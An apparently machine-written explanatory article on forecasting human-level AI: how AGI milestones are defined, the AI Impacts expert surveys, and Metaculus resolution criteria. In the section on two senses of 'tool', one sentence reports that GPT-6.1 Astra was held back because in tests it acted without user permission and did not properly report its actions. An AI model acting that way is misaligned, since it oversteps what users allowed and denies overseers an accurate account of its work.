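# Forecasting human-level AI as one general system or as many specialised tools

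## What a human-level milestone is and why its definition changes the forecast

A human-level milestone is a stated condition under which artificial intelligence (AI) counts as having matched people, and forecasters estimate when that condition will be met. A claim like "human-level AI will probably exist by 2040" is neither true nor false until someone specifies such a condition. The milestone is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, but definitions of AGI differ. Some forecasters ask when machines taken together can do every task, some when a single system can, and some when machines could take over every occupation. These differences reflect a dispute about whether AI improves as one general agent that gets better at everything or as a growing stock of specialised tools.

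Claims that AGI has arrived are hard to compare with forecasts when the term is left undefined, as events in September 2026 showed. On 3 September, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the press to the era of AGI. The same day ARC Prize, the foundation behind a reasoning test on which the model had just set a record, wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI, as Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) recounts. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and he wants continuous learning, better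 memory and more consistent reasoning first. Brockman and Hassabis seem to be two or three years apart, but nobody can tell from the dates alone how much of that gap reflects different views of the technology and how much reflects different definitions of AGI.

### The choices in a definition

Definitions of human-level AI differ in which tasks they count. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter covers most economically valuable work rather than every task. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation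 RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues object that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) excludes physical work and uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost everything, including physical tasks, better and more affordably than people.

Definitions also differ in whom the machine must match. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also called this HLMI, and Sarma and colleagues at one point attach the Müller and Bostrom wording to dates that come from the AI Impacts question. (Below, HLMI always means the AI Impacts version.) Some forecasters instead wait for a system that equals the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) doubts that any of these standards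 is well defined, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "the human level" is not a fixed point. That objection seems right about the bare phrase, but it has less force against a milestone that specifies its comparison group and tests.

A system can also match people without being general. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a buyer whose new human-level system fails at two tasks, and whose supplier replies that most people would fail at them too. Machine abilities are also uneven, so a machine that is at least as good as a person at every skill will be far better at many of them, and AI Impacts therefore expects the first human-level system to look "very super-human". This unevenness is a practical problem for strict milestones. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues that HLMI will come after the developments that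 deserve attention, so even a correct forecast of it could come too late to be useful.

Cost matters because a machine could do everything a person does and still be too expensive to replace one. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that costs ten billion dollars a year to run. It would matter for safety, but it would not put anyone out of work. The HLMI definition excludes such a machine by requiring that machines do the work "more cheaply" than people.

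Feasibility, the point at which a machine could do the work, is also separate from deployment, the point at which machines are doing it. Respondents to the HLMI question are instructed to think about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues add a third stage, when effects on productivity or jobs become measurable. The time between stages has varied widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 can therefore both be right.

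The last choice is whether one system must pass every part of the milestone (the single-system condition) or a collection of systems may. The definition of HLMI refers to "machines", plural, and has no such condition. This difference already affects how people interpret the news. Within days of the Astra announcement, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society therefore does not credit Astra with the discovery.

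In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat a collection of agents as a plausible route to AGI. In this "patchwork AGI", agents that each fall short of general ability pass work among themselves. For example, one agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinating agent assembles a financial report that none of them could have written alone. Patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, which would make it hard to date. The paper proposes watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no single member can solve, across enough fields.

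Having a machine for each task does not guarantee that the machines can work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) treats coordination as an ability separate from skill at the tasks. A team with complementary skills can outperform any member, but only if it can coordinate. The paper cites OpenAI researchers who found that agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour. So "a collection may pass" is ambiguous, because the collection could be a set of separate programs or a working organisation, which is harder to build.

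### Ten tasks and four dates

An invented example shows what these choices do to a date. Suppose that ten tasks make up all human work, and that a separate program first matches people at each of them in a different year, counting from some starting point:

- translating a letter, year 1
- transcribing a court hearing, year 3
- drafting a contract, year 4
- reading an X-ray, year 6
- writing a computer program, year 8
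- preparing a company's accounts, year 11
- tutoring a child, year 15
- running a small research project, year 19
- nursing a patient at home, year 26
- repairing the plumbing of an old house, year 41

Suppose also that in year 47 someone builds the first single system that can do all ten. Four forecasters know all of this in advance, but each has a different rule for when AI has reached the human level.

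| Rule | Milestone date | What decides the date |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks | Year 8 | Writing a computer program |
| Nine in ten | Year 26 | Home nursing |
| All ten | Year 41 | Plumbing |
| All ten by one system | Year 47 | Combining the skills in one system |

The earliest and latest dates are 39 years apart, even though the four forecasters agree on every fact about the technology. A fifth forecaster who leaves out the two physical tasks and requires all of the other eight gets year 19.

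New information also changes the forecasts by different amounts under each rule. If the ten dates are written in order as *t*₁ to *t*₁₀, the half, nine-in-ten and all-ten rules give *t*₅, *t*₉ and *t*₁₀. The one-system date can never be earlier than *t*₁₀, because a system that does all ten tasks must do the last one. If plumbing turns out to be harder than expected and slips to year 60, the half and nine-in-ten forecasts stay the same, the all-ten forecast moves by 19 years, and the one-system forecast moves to year 60 at the earliest. Forecasting when all the tasks will be done therefore means forecasting when the hardest one will be. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a system that beats people in 80 per cent of domains may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20 per cent.

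In December 2024 the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, published the terms of a bet on a milestone of this kind. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks and sets the threshold at eight. The tasks exclude physical work, and success means that a task is technically feasible at modest cost, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two require expert ability, and four, including a Nobel-calibre discovery, would test the limits of the most proficient people. If a machine did all the ordinary and expert tasks but none of the other four, it would score six and Brundage would lose the bet.

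Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* is a smaller exercise that avoids the threshold. A researcher picks hard tasks from their own work, spends 30 to 60 minutes trying to get current models to do each one, and forecasts when the output for each task will be good enough to use. This gives a list of dates like the invented one above, and readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

### Two models of progress

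The example used ten invented dates. A real forecaster has to explain why the dates would fall close together or far apart, and the two models of progress differ on this point.

On the general-agent model, one improvement raises many skills at once through transfer, which means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. A language model trained only to predict the next word can therefore do tasks that nobody trained it to do.

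On the tools model, each skill needs its own data, its own engineering and somebody willing to pay for it. Tomašev and colleagues make an economic case for this, arguing that a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. They add that the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated attempts, usually builds in knowledge of one field and may make the agent worse at others. But the specialised agents in their scenario may all be copies of a single underlying model, so a market full of specialised products can still rest on general learning.

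If the general-agent model is right, AI should reach human level on different tasks at around the same time, because a single advance would bring many of the dates forward. One system would then match humans on all the tasks soon after a collection of systems could. If the tools model is right, the dates should spread out according to the money and data available in each field. Tasks in fields with little of either would then delay any milestone that requires AI to do all tasks. They may also slow the whole economy, an effect that underlies Tom Davidson's model of automation.

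The choice of model changes a forecast even when forecasters agree about each task. Suppose machines have a 90 per cent chance of mastering each of ten tasks by 2040. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that machines master all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If machines will master either all ten or none, the chance is 90 per cent. Requiring only nine of the ten tasks raises the independent figure to about 74 per cent, so a looser definition removes much of the difference between the models.

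Neither expectation about speed necessarily follows. Tomašev and colleagues say a network of narrow agents could become generally capable quite suddenly if someone introduced a better system for distributing the work. A general learner might also improve slowly if each improvement needed far more computing than the one before. The relevant evidence is whether, and how soon, gains in one field have brought gains in unrelated ones.

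### Two senses of "tool"

People who argue about tools and agents often mean different things by "tool". Some mean a system that does only one kind of task, and others mean a system that acts only when a user directs it. A pocket calculator is a tool in both senses, but a system can have one property without the other. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but only when someone types, is a tool only in the second sense. A program that continuously monitors company filings, extracts the figures and sends them on without being asked is a tool only in the first.

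*Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats generality, the ability to work across different contexts and tasks, as a property of its own. It reports a five-level scale whose highest level covers all human cognitive tasks. A system's level does not show how much it does without supervision.

The distinction affects dates because some milestones require both. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems" as well as valuable work. Infobae suggests that people who say AI has reached the human level usually have in mind a system that works under human supervision, while those who deny it often want one that can work unsupervised. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because, in tests, the model sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and did not always properly report what it had done. Evidence that broad systems are displacing narrow ones therefore resolves only part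 of the dispute over tools and agents.

### How forecasting methods use a milestone

Sarma and colleagues sort the field by method, and forecasters using different methods treat the milestone quite differently. Language models drafted most of the review, which the human researchers then checked and revised, and the researchers do not claim it is a systematic survey of the literature. Despite these limits, it is a useful overview of the field.

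In expert surveys, AI researchers give dates or probabilities for a defined milestone. The surveys record what researchers believe but not the model of progress behind each answer, and the answers depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 69 years earlier than the date for the full automation of labour. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where large numbers of people submit predictions, need questions that can eventually be resolved. They therefore use concrete criteria, which are usually narrower than the broad idea of AGI and, according to the review, probably make their dates earlier.

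Compute-based models use quantities such as hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency to estimate the year when enough computing power will be available. Their assumptions, and the effects of those assumptions on the forecast, are explicit. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which uses the human brain and biological evolution as reference points, gave a median of about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022. A model from the research group Epoch AI that does not use these biological reference points gives about 2033. Both models forecast "transformative AI", which is defined by the size of its effect on the economy or society and does not require a machine to match people task by task.

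Trend extrapolation starts from real measurements, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Extending the line assumes that nothing breaks the trend, and somebody still has to decide what length of task would count as human-level. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* describe a sequence of dated events. Their defenders say this forces critics to name the step they reject. Sceptics answer that the whole sequence can be implausible even if each step is plausible.

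No forecasting method has a track record on AGI because, according to the review, AGI has not yet happened. Good results on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues therefore trust the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates more than any particular year. They find that people still disagree substantially even when they share a definition and look at the same data.

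## The AI Impacts surveys: every task against every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. Each time, the researchers expected machines to become capable of every occupation more than fifty years after becoming capable of every task. This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation. The surveys therefore help show how much a forecast date depends on the milestone and how much on the framing of the question.

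### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023 it also included the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 people answered the 2016 survey, about a fifth of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the next two rounds. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 people answered (17 per cent). In 2023 it wrote to everyone whose address it could find and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 answered (15 per cent).

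AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it in September 2026, so respondents had not seen the models released in between. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. After removing people who had received the invitation by mistake, the researchers analysed 1,580 sets of answers.

Low response rates matter only if non-respondents hold different views. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in 2025 to answer critics of the method, points out that the invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention AI risk. Grace and her co-authors also looked up public details of several hundred people who had not replied in 2023. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other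 respondents. A representative sample might therefore give a slightly earlier date. In the 2024 round, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

### What they were asked

The HLMI question is about tasks, while the FAOL question is about occupations. Under the FAOL definition, an occupation becomes fully automatable once machines working without human help could do it better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", which AI Impacts takes to mean that "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work. The instructions about feasibility and the advantages of being human are the same for both questions.

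Nobody gives a single year. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see fixed probabilities and say in how many years the milestone will have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having happened. The other half see fixed years and give the chance that it will have happened within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last of these is 40 years, a slip in an early survey that AI Impacts has kept so that the rounds stay comparable.)

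These two ways of asking should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the fixed-probability group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away and the fixed-year group put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which is closer to what researchers believe, so AI Impacts gives the two groups equal weight, which produces the published date of 2047.

### How three answers become one date

To combine the answers, the researchers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i*'s curve gives to the milestone by year *t*, the combined forecast for that year is the plain average over all *n* people:

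*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50 per cent. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because some people answer "never", which the researchers record as 100 million years. In the raw 2023 data, the mean answer for a 50 per cent chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

Averaging probabilities has its own drawback, which is that the resulting date can be unstable when opinion is split. Suppose two forecasters are certain that a milestone will arrive before 2050 and three are certain that it will not arrive before 2150. The average stays at 40 per cent for a century, and the 50 per cent date falls after 2150. If one of the three changes sides, the date jumps to before 2050. Opinion on FAOL is split in a similar way. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*,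 a reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski (2024) finds that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty. When he applies the original method, the FAOL curve reaches 20 per cent in 2051, 50 per cent in 2110 and 80 per cent only in 2843. On a curve that flat, the 50 per cent date can move by decades when a modest number of people change their minds, so the FAOL date deserves less trust than the HLMI date even as a summary of opinion.

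### The dates

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some of these figures differ between write-ups. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 FAOL forecast as 2136 in their text and 2138 in a table. This looks like rounding, since 2136 is exactly 120 years after the survey. The 2022 date for HLMI was first reported as 2059, and Portfolio also uses that figure. An earlier preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains that small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the date by a year. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio.

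The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has shrunk by almost half since 2022, but both milestones have also come closer, and the gap has not shrunk relative to their distance. FAOL was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

AI Impacts also asks about dozens of specific tasks, 32 of which appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast dates for those tasks moved one year earlier on average, while HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL 48. If respondents worked out the date for all tasks from the dates of separate tasks, as in the ten-task example, a one-year shift in the separate dates would not normally move HLMI by 13 years. A much larger shift in the hardest tasks could explain the gap, but the forecast for proving publishable theorems, among the hardest on the list, hardly moved. It seems more likely that people revised a general impression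 of AI in the year after ChatGPT came out. The revision might have reflected a new belief in general learning systems or a change in mood.

### Why jobs come so much later than tasks

The gap appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting did not create it. Adamczewski's tables for 2023 show that in the fixed-probability group, the median answer for an even chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. In the fixed-year group, the median chance within 20 years was 30 per cent for HLMI and 2 per cent for FAOL. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so differences between the two sets of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Because different people answered each question, the gap does not imply that any individual contradicted themselves.

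Perhaps respondents think a job involves more than its separate tasks. A nurse, for example, has to notice what a patient needs next, which somebody might count as part of the job without listing it as a task. The forecasts for research offer some support for this. In 2023, respondents forecast that it would take 19 years for AI to be able to run a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference, but they expected the occupation "AI researcher" to be automated later than HLMI.

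The forecast date for automating surgeons is also later than the one for HLMI. Together, the forecasts imply that machines will do every task in a hospital better and more cheaply than people before they do the job of a surgeon. This oddity does not depend on the word "all" in "all occupations", since it appears with a single occupation.

It even appears with a single task. Respondents put an even chance of AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, three years after the date for every task. One could reply that a problem no person has solved isn't yet a task that human workers do. But it does look as if people who answer the HLMI question are not thinking about the hardest tasks they can name. (OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list, came less than three years after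 that forecast. If it holds up, 27 years was far too long.)

Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone answering the FAOL question may allow for war or economic collapse, which would delay the date. For a rough calculation, suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and treat the average answers as one person's beliefs. Among respondents who were given fixed years, the average chance of HLMI within ten years, assuming no disruption, was 18.3 per cent, while the average for FAOL, without that assumption, was 6.0 per cent. If *q* is the chance that science continues undisturbed for the decade, the FAOL figure must be at least *q* × 18.3 per cent, so *q* can be no more than about a third. Respondents would have to put the chance of a major disruption of science within ten years at about two thirds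 or more. A few may believe that, but the difference in assumptions isn't a credible explanation for the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers.

Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that too. Since the date for all occupations is the date for the last one, they have already estimated something close to the answer. The survey does not ask the HLMI group to think of the last task.

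The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this explanation. With the most extreme answers discarded, the fixed-probability group's average forecast moved about 32 years earlier for the self-chosen last occupation and about 38 for FAOL, but only 12 for HLMI. The margins of error are wide (roughly 5 to 59 years for the last occupation), but FAOL seems to follow the job that people have just named. If so, the FAOL answers are arguably more careful, since those respondents have at least tried to identify the job that would delay full automation. But dwelling on a few difficult jobs may also make people too pessimistic about all jobs.

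The preprint adds two more possible explanations, which came up when the researchers tested the questions on volunteers. People may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Or they may read FAOL as a question about when firms will actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to think of feasibility. Physical work can't fully explain the difference, because the late occupations respondents named were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or the sciences (77), ahead of healthcare (56) and management (49). Misreading feasibility as adoption is harder to rule out, and it would also explain the late dates for surgeons and AI researchers.

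Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, and the design of the surveys makes it hard to see how they could. The wording, the instruction and the preceding questions all change together. To separate their effects, AI Impacts would have to give some of the HLMI group the list of occupations first, or ask some people about FAOL with the instruction but without the list. Keeping the questions almost identical from round to round has made the trend readable but left the cause of the gap unresolved for ten years. Portfolio reports that the researchers still call the cause unclear in the latest round. The preceding questions are the best-supported explanation, but the data do not show that they account for all 56 years of the gap, or even most of them.

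Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate by asking people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extending each answer in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This can't settle which date is better, because the dispute is about work that belongs to no research area, and plenty of that work could remain undone even after areas such as speech recognition and reinforcement learning reach human level.

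### A range in place of a median

Adamczewski would keep the separate results for HLMI and FAOL available, but he objects to publishing them without a headline result that combines them. Because the two ought to have the same answer, he treats them as two wordings of one question and pools the responses with equal weight. He reports that the median expert gives full automation a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The chance reaches 50 per cent in 2073, but he would prefer that people not quote that year.

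His case for pooling the two dates rests largely on how readers use them. He checked the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, 2047, and one also gave the FAOL date, which was 69 years later.

He also takes the median of people's probabilities at each year instead of the mean. This changes the result a good deal, though he says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He replaces the gamma curve too, because it has only two parameters and can't always pass through three points. In one of the poor fits, a respondent's 90 per cent chance within 150 years became 99.98 per cent. But better curves barely change the combined forecast, so the large uncertainties lie in the questions and the method of averaging.

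A range is a better summary than a single year, but it still understates how far people disagree. For 2048, a quarter of respondents give a chance below 1 per cent and another quarter give one above 60 per cent. Pooling the FAOL and HLMI answers is more doubtful. If the FAOL group has thought about the last job and the HLMI group hasn't thought about the last task, the pooled curve mixes two kinds of answer and doesn't give a date for either milestone. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already pools the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which differ by a factor of two, and that anyone who objects to pooling should object to that too. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't make the pooled date easier to interpret, and the separate dates are more useful for comparing milestones.

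### Machines taken together

Neither milestone requires a single general system. A different machine could do each task or occupation, and in the ten-task example HLMI arrives in year 41 rather than year 47.

In a survey they ran in 2019 and published in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines are "collectively" able to do almost all economically relevant tasks (more than 90 per cent) better than the median person paid to do them. Of the 2,652 researchers they contacted, 524 took part, and the combined forecast gave an even chance of reaching this point by 2060.

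A forecaster who expects thousands of narrow products can therefore give the same date as one who expects a single learner that masters everything. The surveys do not record which of these a respondent expects, so a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is not evidence for either model of progress. People who quote 2047 or 2042 as the date when "an AI" will match humans have added the requirement that a single system do everything, which could only leave the date the same or make it later.

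Zhang and colleagues' milestone is much easier than HLMI, since it leaves out up to a tenth of the tasks and uses the median worker as the standard. Yet their date of 2060 is almost the same as the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys found for every task. Respondents may be reading "every task" as something like "nearly every task".

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. They asked the same people when machines could take over different shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought that about 22 per cent of these tasks could already be automated and that 60 per cent could be within ten years. The median forecasts gave an even chance of reaching 90 per cent within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50 years. These forecasts imply that going from 90 to 99 per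 cent would take as long as reaching 90 per cent from the time of the survey.

Counted from 2018, the 99 per cent milestone falls in about 2068, later than the 2061 and 2060 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for 100 per cent. The comparison between surveys is loose and if anything understates the difference, because one of the three conferences was devoted to human-level AI and its attendees gave earlier dates than the others. The difference again suggests that the HLMI answers leave out the last few tasks. When people have to give separate dates for 90 and 99 per cent, they forecast a long final stretch, and a date in the next century for the last occupation looks less odd than it does beside the HLMI date.

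### What respondents expect after HLMI

AI Impacts also asks what would happen after HLMI, which bears on takeoff, the time AI takes to go from one level of ability to a much higher one. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. The median chance that AI vastly better than people at every profession would exist was 10 per cent within two years of HLMI and 60 per cent within thirty. The last figure was 50 per cent in 2016 and the other three were the same, although researchers have since brought their forecast date for HLMI forward by almost twenty years.

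Another question presents the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technology, including further work on AI, and within five years progress could become more than ten times faster. The median answer gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. That seems slightly inconsistent with a 20 per cent chance of dramatic acceleration in two years, although the periods differ and a person can find the argument sound without expecting the acceleration to happen immediately.

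A bigger problem is that the question covers the two years after HLMI. The argument begins when AI does nearly all research, which could happen before machines can also do jobs such as nursing and plumbing. Much of the acceleration could then come before HLMI, and the question would miss it. But in these surveys, the forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher is later than the date for HLMI. Someone who expects AI research to need people for years after machines can do every task has good reason to expect the acceleration to start slowly.

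## Metaculus and the LEAP panel: how a forecasting question decides that AGI has arrived

Unlike the AI Impacts survey, a forecasting platform scores its users, so someone has to specify in advance what would count as AGI and who will decide whether it has arrived. Metaculus uses two lists of tests. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts and practised forecasters, relies on whether its panellists later agree that AGI has arrived. The resulting dates are about twenty years apart, partly because the rules differ.

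### Four tests for a "weakly general" system

The older and easier of the two Metaculus questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which Anthony (2020), a user of the platform, opened in January of that year. An early version of the text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, used the term AGI for a system that passes the same four tests. One system has to do all of these things, each of which a typical college-educated person could easily do:

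- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that judges cannot tell from people in written conversation
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd problems, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "the ladder did not fit in the van because it was too long"
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
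- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

The first three look easy for current models. Blockchain News (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that leading models had met every requirement except the Atari game. A second-hand account of a social media post is thin evidence, but the claim is plausible. The SAT requirement was hard to verify because the original text allowed fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, and developers do not publish full lists of what they train on. Outsiders could confirm a model's score but could not check whether its training data stayed within that limit.

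In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an explorer hunts for keys and treasure among traps. A player can go a long time without scoring, so a program that learns by trial and error has very little to learn from. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on seven Atari games of this kind, with a prompt that listed only the available actions. The model identified that it had to fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves.

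GPT-4o's successors play much better. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play through all of Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The same method might not satisfy the Metaculus rule. The rule allows only visual input, but CozyBlaze's software gave the model the character's position as well as screenshots. The software also paused the game whenever the model was thinking, which makes precise timing much easier. The rule's phrase "the equivalent of" leaves it unclear whether paused time counts towards the 100 hours, but a 24-hour run would be within the limit either way.

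The question was still open on 26 October 2026, probably because nobody has put one current model through all four tests under the stated conditions, and a developer has little to gain from doing so. Under the rules, a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system could pass would also be enough. Greg Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch do not meet that standard, because he did not say that Astra could pass the four tests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. If people disputed a developer's statement, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would vote on it.

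### What the word "unified" excludes

Metaculus requires a "unified" system, which must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". Without this condition, an engineer could pass all four tests by combining a chatbot, a pronoun solver, an exam solver and a program trained only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a switch that sends each input to the right one. That combination would need another program to handle a fifth task. Metaculus suggests that a system could show it is unified by explaining its reasoning on an SAT problem, or by reporting its progress and naming objects while playing the game.

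This is a single-system condition, which the AI Impacts milestones lack. The patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe would probably fail it, however much work its network of agents could do. The condition seems to have influenced at least some bets. Manifold, a rival site, opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. One trader bet against it, citing the Atari game and the unified-system requirement, and has so far been right under the Metaculus rules.

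A system could show the suggested signs and still violate the prohibition, though. A language model that reads the log of a separate game-playing program could report progress fluently, even if the two programs shared nothing else. On the other hand, a capable agent with a computer might write its own small program to play the game. That program would be a specialised sub-system, but no person would have had to build it, and it would be odd to consider the agent less general because it wrote one.

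A verdict could also depend on whether the harness counts as part of the system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. The Metaculus text doesn't settle any of these cases, so the three-person vote would have to.

### The harder question

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), opened in August 2020 and has the same clause about unity. Its tests need only be achievable by "at least some humans". Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces the rules in full.

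The Turing test here lasts two hours and includes images and audio. The organisers tell the judges to ask questions that favour people and to try to expose the machine. One success is enough if Metaculus staff think the test is well designed. Current chatbots can hold a long conversation, but that does not show that they could pass as human for two hours with hostile judges. A model trained to say it is an AI would also have to pretend otherwise.

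The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. This requirement is probably the furthest from what language models do now, since better reasoning does not by itself provide dexterity.

The third requirement uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The system needs an average of 90 per cent and at least 75 per cent in every subject. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) was still collecting forecasts in November 2025, when the median forecast was January 2026.

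The last requirement is that the system solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with only its first answer to each problem counted. Astra can probably do this, given the professional software work that OpenAI advertises, but strong results on newer coding tests do not count as an APPS score.

The harder question should have closed if one system had publicly met all four requirements. It could also close on a developer's statement or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts, whereas in the easier question the vote is used to settle disputes. Expert judgement may therefore decide even the harder question, although its scores are given to one decimal place.

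### What the medians record

Half of the community's probability falls before the median date. The ranges below contain the middle half.

| Date of copy | "Weakly general" system | "First general" system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (approximate) | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
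| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
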